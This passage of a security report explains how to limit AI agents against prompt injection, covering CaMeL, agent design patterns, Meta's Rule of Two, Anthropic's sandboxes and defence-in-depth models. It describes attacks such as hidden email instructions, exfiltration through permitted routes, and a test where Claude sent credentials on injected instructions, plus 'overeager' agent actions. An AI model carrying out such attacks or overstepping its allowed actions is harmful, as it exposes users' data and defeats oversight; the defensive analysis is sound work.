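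They did not count vulnerabilities, and the percentages are a poor guide to the security benefit. More than 80% of the pieces of GPU code they removed were for other types of GPU, so the machine could not have loaded them anyway. Removing CPU functions is more likely to help, because an intruder can sometimes use code that a program has loaded but never calls.

Removing code can also cause new problems. A successful test shows only that the tested task still works. Code that handles a corrupt image or a forged log-in may not run during a normal test, so a tool could delete it as unused. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly warned that normal use does not reveal security errors. Zhang and Ali-Eldin describe most tools for deleting code from compiled programs as unreliable, which is partly why they developed their own.

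A smaller container can also be harder to scan. Trivy and Grype, the two scanners in the 2022 study, rely partly on operating-system files that the removal process may delete. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote another program to check whether the files linked to each known vulnerability were still present. A company that relied on an ordinary scan might think its container was safer than it was.

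Avoiding unnecessary installations is a less risky first step. For example, a company can build one container for training and another for running the finished model, and leave the training tools out of the second. Engineers can then review a list of packages, which is easier than checking thousands of automatic deletions.

### Tools, data and network routes

Removing a permission works even against attacks that go undetected, while a filter can stop only the attacks it detects. If the support assistant's lookup tool never returns card numbers, no wording in an email can make the model reveal them.

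The company has to remove the permission outside the model, because telling the model in the prompt not to use the refund tool leaves the tool available, and a prompt injection might cause the model to use it. The table lists some things the company could remove. It assumes the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model writes or has placed malicious code in the serving software.

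| What the company removes | What the attacker can no longer do through the assistant | What the attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool | Issue a refund | Make the assistant promise one |
| Card numbers and home addresses from lookup results | Obtain them from the lookup tool | Obtain the rest of the record |
| Permission to change records | Redirect a delivery | Read records |
| The ability to email anyone except the sender | Email a customer's data to somebody else | Request data in an email and receive it in the reply |
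| Network connections other than those to the model provider and mail server | Send stolen data directly to a separate server | Hide data in a permitted email |
| Stored emails more than a year old | Steal them in a later break-in | Steal newer emails or old copies in backups |

The last column shows why removing one thing is rarely enough. If the company stops the assistant from writing to strangers, an attacker can still write to it first, so the company would also have to limit which records the assistant can open for each sender. A scanner like Trivy that has no publishing token can still leak any other secrets it can reach.

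NCSC recommends that a model return only its answer, without details such as confidence scores, unless the user or another process needs them. Attackers can use confidence scores to tell whether a small change to a prompt has brought them closer to success. Hiding the scores makes an attack harder, but NCSC warns that some attacks need only the final answer. Engineers may need detailed output to diagnose faults, so NCSC suggests giving different roles different levels of access.

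Old data can remain exposed after a company deletes it, because models can memorise parts of their training data. If the company trained a model on customers' emails, deleting the emails from its database would not remove any that the model had memorised. It might have to retrain the model without them or stop using it. To identify the affected models, the company needs to know which dataset it used to train each one. NCSC's list of useful records includes this, along with how long the company should keep each dataset and how it should destroy it.

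Deleting too much can make an attack harder to investigate. NCSC also wants companies to keep enough log data to investigate a break-in they don't discover immediately. In LiteLLM's October attack, more than four months passed between the exposure of the key and its use. The support company could keep its record of who used which tool for a long time and delete the text of the emails much sooner.

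### A small trusted core: seL4

The strongest evidence for keeping the trusted core small comes from operating systems. An operating system's *kernel* manages memory and hardware and controls what other programs may do. Linux has a *monolithic* kernel, meaning it also contains services such as device drivers, file systems and networking. As SensorsTechForum explains, an attacker who takes over one of these services has compromised the whole system. The entire kernel is therefore part of every application's trusted core.

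A *microkernel* contains only the most basic functions. Other services run as separate programs with limited permissions, so an attacker who takes over the network driver does not automatically control the file system.

*Monolithic OS design is flawed*, a forum post that quotes a 2018 study of Linux, puts Linux at 26 million lines of code and mentions an optimistic estimate of 0.5 defects per thousand lines. At that rate, Linux would have about 13,000 defects, and the microkernel seL4, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler, would have about five.

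Its developers wanted to eliminate even those. *seL4*, their article about the project, describes a computer-checked mathematical proof that the C code does what its specification requires. Unlike tests, the proof covers every possible input. The original proof assumed that the hardware, assembler code, start-up code and compiler (which translates C into instructions for the processor) were correct. According to the seL4 project's *seL4 Proofs*, the proofs now extend to the binary code that the processor runs and also cover specific security properties.

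The proofs do not cover some risks. A cosmic ray can disrupt the hardware, for example, and according to the project's seL4 website, no proof can give an absolute guarantee about the physical world. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists two other areas as work in progress: a version for several processor cores, and protection against attackers who learn secrets by measuring how long operations take.

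Verification is also expensive. In a blog post, *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), Gernot Heiser, one of the researchers behind seL4, estimates that the original verification took about 12 person-years and that the whole approach cost two to three times as much as developing a similar system with ordinary quality checks. The effort grows with the square of the code's size. Extending that rule to the 26 million lines of Linux gives more than 100 million person-years. This is not a real estimate, but it shows why Heiser considers verifying Linux "completely out of the question".

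Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The jury is in*, asked how much a small kernel would help against real flaws. They examined critical vulnerabilities in Linux and judged whether each would still be possible, and how serious it would be, in a system built on a microkernel. They concluded that a verified microkernel would completely eliminate 40% of them. Slashdot's *Linux Study Argues Monolithic OS Design Leads To Critical Exploits* quotes further results from the paper. Together, the figures imply that of every 100 critical flaws:

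- 29 would disappear with any microkernel-based design
- another 11 would disappear if the microkernel were also verified
- 17 would remain but with low severity
- 39 would be less than critical but above low severity
- 4 would remain critical.

Most of the eliminated flaws would therefore disappear because of the system's structure, even without a proof. This structure includes barriers as well as a small core. A microkernel-based system still needs drivers and file systems, so it may not have much less code in total, but its designers have moved these parts out of the core and separated them from one another. The study therefore supports making the trusted core smaller, but it does not show that a system with fewer barriers is safer.

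The percentages also need some caution. Biggs and colleagues judged how Linux flaws would behave in a different design, and did not attack two working systems with the same features. Every flaw in the sample was already critical, so none could become more serious. A list of Linux flaws also excludes any new ones that a microkernel design might introduce, for example in the communication between services. Heiser has an obvious interest in the result, although he does not claim that microkernels are invulnerable. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) says researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial microkernel-based systems.

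Nobody could verify the support assistant's language model in the same way. The seL4 proof shows that the code matches a complete specification, but Sculley and colleagues observed that people use machine learning for tasks they cannot fully specify. Much of the software beneath the model is also hard to inspect. Zhang and Ali-Eldin point out that some of Nvidia's libraries are proprietary and that no public specification describes how its GPU code is organised.

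But the company can keep the model and those libraries out of the trusted core by having the database control which record the assistant may open. The database's check and the code that identifies the sender are ordinary software that engineers can make small enough to review thoroughly.

### Where removal reaches its limits

Removal works best when a system has one well-defined job. Zhang and colleagues could delete so much from their containers because companies normally use separate ones for training and for running models. They say that containers with many functions would need better tools. A support assistant may lose little without its refund tool, but the designers of a general-purpose assistant cannot know in advance which tools nobody will need, because people value it for helping with tasks the designers did not anticipate. NCSC accepts that restricting a model's effects may also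 restrict its benefits.

One compromise is to grant permissions separately for each task. Summarising a document, for instance, does not require permission to send email. But something still has to decide which permissions each task needs. If a model decides, an attacker may be able to influence the decision, which is one reason to use fixed rules instead.

A company can also simplify its own system by moving complexity to a supplier. If it rents a model over the internet, the supplier maintains PyTorch, GPU drivers and large containers, and may well do so better than the company would. But the company cannot inspect the supplier's software closely, and a failure at the supplier could affect many customers at once. The NCSC notes that rented and pre-trained models remove many costs but have their own security problems. An attacker may be able to develop an attack on a widely available base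 model and then use it against services built on that model.

Finally, a small system may depend on a single barrier. Suppose the company removes so much from the support assistant that only the database check protects customers' records. Reviewers can examine that check closely, which makes an error less likely, but if they miss one, nothing else will stop an attacker from reading the records. Removing data can at least limit the loss, because the attacker cannot steal card numbers that the database no longer holds.

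## Fixed rules that limit what a model can cause

The support assistant cannot answer customers without permission to read their emails, look up their records and send replies. But the company can limit how the model uses those permissions by setting fixed rules in ordinary software outside the model. Engineers who take this approach assume that somebody will eventually mislead the model, and they write the rules to keep the resulting damage small.

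Fixed rules apply both defence in depth and simplicity. They add a barrier between the attacker and the harm, and engineers can keep that barrier small enough to check.

### Limiting actions instead of detecting attacks

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the NCSC, David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent defence, because nothing inside them separates instructions from data. Training, special markings and detectors can make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but they may never rule it out.

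David C compares the model to a *confused deputy*, a program that an outsider tricks into using its permissions on the outsider's behalf. The article therefore advises designers to rely more on safeguards that limit what the system can do and contain no language model. One simple rule, from an online discussion, is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. For example, while handling an email, the support assistant could do only what the sender could do by logging in to the company's website.

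Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, accept that a learned detector makes attacks harder, because the attacker has to fool the detector as well as the model. But a detector cannot guarantee to stop every attack. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes further and calls a detector that catches 99% of attacks useless, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses. This is too harsh if attackers get only a few attempts or gain little from each success. But they can try as often as they like against an assistant that reads email from anyone.

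A rule layer can also be a detector, and Yang's rule layer missed about half of the harmful cloud actions. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because attackers can reword a prompt in endless ways. A limit instead allows only specified actions and blocks everything else, however the attacker words the prompt.

### How CaMeL handles an email

One of the first major designs of this kind was CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It treats the user's request as trusted and text from emails, files and web pages as untrusted. It extends a 2023 design by Willison, who named prompt injection.

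Willison illustrates CaMeL with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The system handles the request in five steps:

1. A *privileged model* receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
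2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. A *quarantined model*, which has no tools, reads the email and returns Bob's address. The program accepts only an answer in the form of an email address, and the privileged model never receives it.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
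5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool. If the address is one that the user's policies trust, the message goes out. If not, the system can ask the user to approve it.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that inspect a tool call and its arguments, then return "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Such a function is short enough for an engineer to read and test, unlike a guard model.

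Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to delete the inbox. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it has no tool for deleting anything, and the program contains no such step. The hidden text could instead give the attacker's address as Bob's. The plan alone does not prevent this, because it requires sending a message to whatever address is extracted. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this weakness in Willison's earlier design and added the labels and policies to deal with it. In CaMeL, the interpreter labels the address as coming from an untrusted email, so the policy stops the message or refers it to the user.

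The attacker would gain little in this case, because the privileged model wrote the reminder without seeing any private data. Debenedetti and colleagues use a more serious example, in which the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. An attacker who put a false address in the meeting notes could then receive the document.

CaMeL therefore has two barriers. The plan limits which actions can happen, and the policies limit which data those actions can use. According to tests in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a rival system, the policies are essential. CaMeL let many attacks through when policy checking was turned off. Turning it on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks.

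This kind of separation does not work for some requests. If a user asks the assistant to pay the bill described in a document, the document has to determine the payment. A label showing that the details came from an untrusted file does not establish whether the bill is genuine. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four separately developed systems had trouble with a case like this, and CaMeL's designers exclude it from the attacks they aim to prevent.

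### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL. In each test, a coordinating agent divided the work among specialised agents, and every agent had its own copy of CaMeL.

CaMeL lowered the completion rate on a set of 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The security results come from a different benchmark, with 949 attack cases for each model.

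| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the average improvement. In the tests, CaMeL made GPT-5.5 less useful with no measured gain in security, because no attack had succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5. That possibility is the main argument for accepting the loss of usefulness with a newer model, since CaMeL's limits on an agent's actions do not depend on the model resisting the attack.

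*SecureClaw* (2026), which describes another rival system, reports a greater loss of usefulness. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The comparison used CaMeL's released code with an adapter to fit the benchmark, which may have caused some of the failures. Researchers promoting an alternative also have less reason to improve CaMeL's score.

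Part of the loss comes from CaMeL planning before it reads any data. An ordinary agent can read a search result and adjust if the dates are in an unusual format, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write the code that handles the result without seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe every tool's output before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks. They regard this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

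Planning is harder when an agent operates a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares plans for such tasks with plans for AgentDojo, a common benchmark for agents that use tools. The average computer-use plan had 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with 5 calls and 52 lines for AgentDojo. It also had about 10 times as many *branches*, points where the program chooses between different next steps, with about 40 compared with about 4. A language model's answer determined the choice at about 24 of the branches in the computer-use plan.

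Untrusted text can still influence which of these branches the program takes. If the program phones the user about urgent emails and files the rest, an attacker can trigger a call by making an email seem urgent. The attacker cannot add steps to the plan, but a plan with 40 branches offers many more combinations than one with four. A plan can become too long for a user to check even if the interpreter and policies stay small.

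Copying only part of CaMeL's design may not help much. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate on an agent's commands that kept CaMeL's idea of a policy based only on the trusted request. The gate did not clearly reduce successful attacks. Of the defences added in that part of the study, only a model trained to resist prompt injection measurably improved security. The result applies to that gate and not to CaMeL as a whole, but it shows that a fixed rule can do worse than a learned defence if it controls the wrong thing.

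### When agents give instructions to other agents

CaMeL's guarantee depends on a trusted request, which is easy to identify when a person types it. When one agent calls another, the first agent's message becomes the second agent's request. If that message includes text from an email, the second agent may treat that text as trusted instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a group of agents can be insecure even if each one satisfies CaMeL's guarantee on its own. In their tests, every attack that succeeded despite CaMeL exploited this gap. The average success rate was only 0.2%, but an attacker who knew about the gap could concentrate on it.

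Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to data when it passes between agents. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against multi-CaMeL. Its completion rate on the professional tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separate copies of CaMeL, or 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models.

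### Six design patterns

Designers can use the same principle without building a full interpreter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CaMeL, describe six patterns for limiting agents so that untrusted text they have read cannot trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model cannot invent actions or read their results; it only picks from a fixed list | Get the model to pick the wrong item on the list |
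| Plan then execute | Tool results cannot add steps to the plan | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document cannot use harmful tools or affect how other models read other documents | Get that one document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools cannot read untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Corrupt the information that the second model extracts |
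| Code then execute | Untrusted text cannot rewrite the program that carries out the task | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The model that writes the final answer cannot read the user's original prompt | Influence the search or query made from that prompt |

CaMeL follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds labels and policies. The simpler patterns suit narrower jobs. For example, an assistant might have to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly accepted, as a forged invoice could be, but it cannot make the assistant send other files to a stranger.

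Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also apply the patterns to an assistant that manages email and a calendar. A user might ask it to send today's schedule to a manager. With a fixed plan, instructions hidden in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but they can change the message's content. Replying to an outsider is riskier, because the plan already includes sending that person a message. If the outsider's email misleads the model, the reply might include private information. Asking the user to check the draft helps, but even a careful user can miss information an attacker has hidden in it.

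Because every pattern leaves some attacks possible, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining them. They acknowledge that the patterns work by preventing agents from doing arbitrary tasks, and they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. In ten case studies, they discuss possible designs but do not measure how often attacks succeed or how much useful work each design can do.

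### Meta's Rule of Two

A designer may want a quicker check before choosing a pattern. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers one, intended for use until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

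Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker could send it a spam email with instructions to collect private messages and forward them. This attack needs all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it. Email-Bot could read messages only from trusted senders, run without access to private data, or send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

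If a task needs all three properties, Meta says that a person or some other reliable check should approve the agent's actions. An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session, if the change breaks the attack path. For example, it might search the web first and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening internal files.

The support assistant has all three properties, and removing any one entirely would make it much less useful, because it would have to stop reading strangers' emails, stop opening customers' records or wait for an employee to approve every reply. The database check is a compromise that lets the assistant open only the sender's record. But the Rule of Two treats access to private data as something an agent either has or lacks, so it doesn't clearly show how much this compromise helps. The rule works well for identifying dangerous designs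 but is less useful for comparing partly restricted ones.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and defence in depth. The rule does not address ordinary mistakes by the agent or false information in its answers, and a user may approve a warning without reading it. Meta hopes that other AI systems will eventually be able to approve an agent's actions. That would save people's time, but the decision would again depend on a learned model.

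### A sandbox instead of repeated approval

Anthropic has replaced many human approvals with a fixed boundary in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs on a developer's computer. Originally, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed one or ran most commands. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic says that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each. The approval rate alone does not show that users were careless, since many of the requests were probably harmless.

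Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox with two limits. Claude can change files only inside the folder it is working in, and it can connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program that Claude starts. Within them, Claude can run commands without the developer's approval. The developer can allow or refuse any attempt to cross them.

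The network and file limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, a misled agent could send the developer's secret keys to an attacker. Without the file limit, it could alter the system and escape the network limit.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, so developers could give each remaining request more thought. This figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

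Anthropic also built auto mode, in which a learned classifier, instead of a person, decides whether a command is safe. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude goes further than the user wanted. Anthropic recommends it as one layer inside a sandbox, because the sandbox still restricts any action the classifier misses.

An internal Anthropic test in February 2026 showed why those limits are useful. A researcher posing as a colleague persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that included instructions to send secret credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. A classifier had little basis for flagging the request because it came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections could have stopped the theft.

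The right boundary also depends on who is using the system. Developers can often judge whether a command is dangerous, but most office workers cannot. Anthropic therefore designed Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, to run commands in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user chooses to share.

### How boundaries fail

An interpreter, a sandbox and a set of policies all add new code to the trusted core. Anthropic found that the standard components it used, which other engineers had tested for years, were dependable, while its own additions contained flaws. Researchers reported three cases in which part of a project could take effect before Claude Code asked the user whether to trust that project. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the project's settings.

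Another failure involved a connection that Cowork needed to work. Anthropic's network filter checked where data was going and correctly allowed traffic to the company's own service. An outside researcher found that a malicious file could use this permitted route to send a user's files to an attacker. The rule had worked as written but allowed more than its designers had realised. The filter now also checks that each request belongs to the user's own session.

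A boundary can also interfere with another layer of defence. Many companies run software that monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity, but this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect records of Claude's actions afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Someone also has to write and update the policies. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there. A company has to decide this for every tool. A rule such as "Send email only to known contacts" gives little protection if the assistant can add contacts after reading an email. Willison worries about leaving such decisions to ordinary users, because even after two decades of involvement in application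 security he finds complicated permission settings difficult. A policy that asks for approval too often would also bring back the problem that Anthropic's sandbox was meant to reduce.

*CaMeLoT* identifies a further limit of CaMeL's policies, which is that each examines one action at the moment it happens, while some rules concern a sequence of actions. A shop might allow any single refund below £50 but want a manager to approve the fourth refund to the same customer in a week. A policy that checks only the current refund would allow all four. *CaMeLoT* proposes adding *temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about the order of events. This can express such requirements, but engineers then have another language to learn and check.

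Even under a correct policy, an assistant can cause harm through permitted actions, such as sending a reply that promises a refund the company will not pay. The company could restrict replies to approved templates, but the assistant then could not answer unusual questions.

Engineers can design a sound boundary but set it up wrongly. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured test environments had let its models reach the systems of real organisations. Engineers can catch some of these mistakes by testing the boundary before they start the model, for example by confirming from inside the environment that a forbidden connection fails. They need to repeat the test whenever the configuration changes.

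## One strong barrier or several weaker ones

An engineer who finds a mistake in a sandbox can spend the next month making the sandbox more reliable or building a second barrier behind it. A company with a fixed budget has to choose between a few strong layers and a larger number of weaker ones.

Delaney (2025) examined this choice in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* because he had only ever heard people recommend defence in depth. His essay argues both sides but gives no measurements. Several mathematical models of the same choice help to show what each argument depends on.

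### Reasons to spread the budget

Spending more on one barrier usually brings diminishing returns. Delaney's example is that the thousandth nuclear warhead adds far less deterrence than the tenth. Engineers likewise tend to make the easiest improvements to a filter first, and after that the same money may do more good on a layer nobody has worked on.

*Defense in Depth: The Basics of Blockade and Delay* (Lohn, 2019) puts this argument into equations. It assumes that a defence costs more as its miss rate approaches a minimum that no amount of money can remove. If that minimum is close to zero, a barrier that misses 1% of attacks costs ten times as much as one that misses 10%. Two 10% barriers with independent misses would then match the 1% barrier for a fifth of the price. In Lohn's own example, the best purchase is a modest number of medium-strength defences. When defences tend to fail together,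 buying more of them becomes a poorer substitute for buying better ones.

Lohn chose his price formula for its general shape and did not base it on real prices. If a barrier with a 1% miss rate cost only twice as much as one with a 10% miss rate, buying two of the weaker barriers would save nothing, and any overlap in their misses would mean less protection for the same money. His model also leaves out the risk that each layer itself adds.

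Some threats need separate controls, however strong each control is. Delaney points out that screening orders for synthetic DNA cannot prevent a natural pandemic, and that monitoring animals for disease can miss a disease that somebody made. A perfect filter on the support assistant's email would likewise do nothing about a stolen staff password. This is a reason to put a barrier on every route, but not to put several on the same route.

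Unknown flaws are a better reason to put several barriers on the same route. Delaney writes that people are bad at proving real systems safe, and that even carefully checked code may contain a flaw that only an attacker has found. If the first barrier has such a flaw, a second can still stop the attacker.

Several barriers may also give defenders time to respond. Lohn considers attackers who break one barrier after another while defenders look for broken barriers and repair them. He says the number of barriers should exceed the time defenders need to discover and remove an attacker, divided by the time the attacker needs to break one barrier. If those times are ten days and two days, defenders need more than five barriers.

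That rule assumes that every broken barrier remains a clue. For attackers who cover their tracks, Lohn gives a different formula:

chance of getting through unnoticed = e^(−λτn)

Here λ is the rate at which defenders notice an attack in progress, τ is the time needed to break each barrier, and n is the number of barriers. If defenders take ten days on average to notice an attack, λ is 0.1 per day, and an attacker has a 37% chance of getting through five two-day barriers unnoticed. One barrier that took ten days to break would give the same result. The time an attack takes is therefore a reason to build slow barriers and monitor them well, but it is a reason to build several only if they are a cheaper way to cause the delay.

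*Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (2022) models a site with two rings of sensors and a limited surveillance budget. An outer ring may stop fewer intruders but still supply information that helps direct the inner ring's sensors to the right places.

### Reasons to concentrate it

Delaney's main argument for one strong barrier is that each extra weak barrier hardly hinders an attacker above a certain level of skill. He argues that no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would keep out a government's hackers if they could use flaws that nobody else had discovered.

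Suppose 10% of attackers are experts, and each of a company's filters stops every amateur but no experts. One filter misses 10% of attackers, and ten filters together still miss the same 10%. Only a barrier that stops experts would lower that rate.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a related result in a model of AI agents in finance. A defender divides a fixed budget between detecting attacks and preventing them. Once the attacker is capable enough, the defender does best by spending the whole budget on prevention. In the model, however, detection can itself contribute to the most extreme losses, so the result is weak evidence about systems where detection has no such side effect.

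Concentrating the budget can also make the defences easier to check. Each added layer creates more interactions to understand, which makes a mistake in the overall safety argument more likely, and staff may check each layer less carefully because they rely on the others. Delaney applies this to the hardest case he can think of, a claim that an AI system far more capable than people has the goals its developers intended. He would much rather have one strong, fairly simple argument in which people can check every step than many separate, rather vague ones.

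He cautions that even an argument that appears to show a tiny risk may contain a mistake in its method. Strong arguments of this kind are also hard to find, and the proof of seL4 is a rare example in ordinary software.

Two of Delaney's other reasons are more practical. A team with only one researcher may achieve more by working on a single layer than by dividing that person's time between several. Defences can also differ greatly in value for money. He suggests that, early in the Covid pandemic, faster testing and approval of vaccines might have been a better investment than the many other measures, although he gives no figures.

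In a reply to the essay, Chris Leong compared a stack of weak layers to six children standing in a line in front of a tank, which nobody would call defence in depth. Another commenter, zeshen, objected to Delaney's framing of the choice. In safety engineering, zeshen wrote, people add barriers because even a very good one may fail, and this has never justified making each barrier weaker.

Nuclear practice supports zeshen's account. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides defence in depth into levels, and the first requires conservative design and high quality in construction and operation. According to another IAEA publication, properly applied defence in depth ensures that even combined failures at more than one level do not lead to harm, a standard that a series of poor filters would not meet.

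Delaney answered that resources are limited, so somebody still has to choose between more layers and better ones. Both points are sound. Defence in depth does not justify building weak barriers, but a company with one spare engineer cannot use the principle to decide where that engineer should work.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the support company can buy either one barrier that misses 1% of attacks or two that miss 10% each, for the same price. This comparison disfavours the weaker barriers, because under Lohn's formula the price of the strong one would buy about ten weaker ones. The figures in the table are invented, except for the correlation of 0.43, which comes from Yang's tests of the Haiku and Opus judges.

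| Arrangement | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|
| One strong barrier | 1% |
| Two weaker barriers, independent misses | 1% |
| Two weaker barriers, correlation of 0.43 | 4.9% |
| One strong barrier with a 5% chance of a hidden flaw | 6.0% |
| Two weaker barriers, correlation of 0.43, each with a 5% chance of a hidden flaw | 5.6% |
| One strong barrier with a 5% chance of a hidden flaw, and a separate 10% barrier behind it | 0.6% |

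If the weaker barriers miss attacks independently, together they stop as many as the strong one. If their misses have a correlation of 0.43, the formula for correlated misses gives a combined miss rate of 4.9%, almost five times that of the strong barrier.

This changes if the strong barrier might have an undiscovered flaw that makes it useless. With a 5% chance of such a flaw, the expected miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%. The company will never observe this average, because its barrier will miss either 1% of attacks, which is far more likely, or all of them.

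The weaker barriers may also have hidden flaws. If each has an independent 5% chance of being useless, the chance that both are useless is 1 in 400, and the pair's expected miss rate is 5.6%. With these numbers, the pair is better if each barrier's chance of a hidden flaw is above about 4.6%, and the single strong barrier is better below that. Engineers can estimate ordinary miss rates by testing, but they have to judge the chance of a hidden flaw from how thoroughly people have been able to check the barrier. The comparison therefore depends heavily on simplicity, because simpler barriers are easier to check.

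The last row describes a larger purchase than either original option. Adding a separate barrier that misses 10% of attacks behind the strong one reduces the expected miss rate from about 6% to about 0.6%, or to 0.9% if the second barrier also has a 5% chance of being useless. Most of the benefit comes in the rare case where the strong barrier has failed completely, because the company then misses 10% of attacks instead of all of them.

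Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied a similar combination. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor with two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, and it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might be able to argue that its design has no faults.

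For such a pair, Littlewood and Rushby prove that:

chance that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

Here p_A is the chance that the complex system fails on a particular demand, and p_B is the chance that the simple system contains any fault that could cause a critical failure. On the pessimistic assumption that a simple system with a fault always fails when the complex one does, the chance that both fail on a demand is p_A times p_B. Multiplying is valid because whether the simple system has a fault does not vary from one demand to the next, so the complex system's failure on a difficult demand does not change the chance that the simple one has a fault. The shared difficulty that caused trouble for Knight and Leveson's programs therefore does not affect the product.

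In practice, assessors do not know either figure exactly, and the two systems may still share a sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term for common causes, and they suggest a value of 1 in 100,000. If the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, the estimated chance of both failing on a demand is about 1 in 50,000.

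The formula was designed for accidents, in which demands arrive by chance. An attacker may instead choose only inputs that the complex system misses, which brings p_A close to 1, so that only p_B limits the danger. If the support assistant has a guard model and a database check, a skilled attacker may get past the guard almost every time. Protection then depends mostly on whether the database check is free of faults, so the company should pay for a careful review of that check before it pays for a better guard. A guard model cannot serve as the simple system, because nobody could credibly claim that it never fails.

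### What attackers learn from failed attempts

Miss rates describe a single attempt, but many attackers can try again. When they can, the value of a second barrier depends on what they learn from each failed attempt.

Suppose an attempt must pass two stages and has a 1 in 100 chance of passing each one. Each stage alone takes 100 attempts on average. If the system reveals which stage failed, and the attacker can keep whatever worked at the first stage while working on the second, the whole attack takes about 200 attempts. If the system reveals only that the attempt failed, the attacker has to pass both stages in the same attempt. The chance of this is 1 in 10,000, so the attack takes about 10,000 attempts.

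With three stages, an attacker needs 300 attempts with feedback and one million without it. Feedback makes the attempts needed for each stage add up instead of multiply, which removes most of the benefit of having several stages. A single barrier that takes 10,000 attempts to break has no intermediate result to reveal, so a company that cannot hide its feedback has more reason to invest in one strong barrier.

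The CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) describes a flaw in a feature for connecting devices to home Wi-Fi networks. The feature used an eight-digit PIN, which should allow 100 million combinations. But the router's error messages revealed whether the first four digits were correct, so an attacker could guess each half separately. The last digit was a checksum calculated from the others, which left only three unknown digits in the second half. An attacker therefore needed at most 11,000 attempts, 10,000 for the first half and 1,000 for the second.

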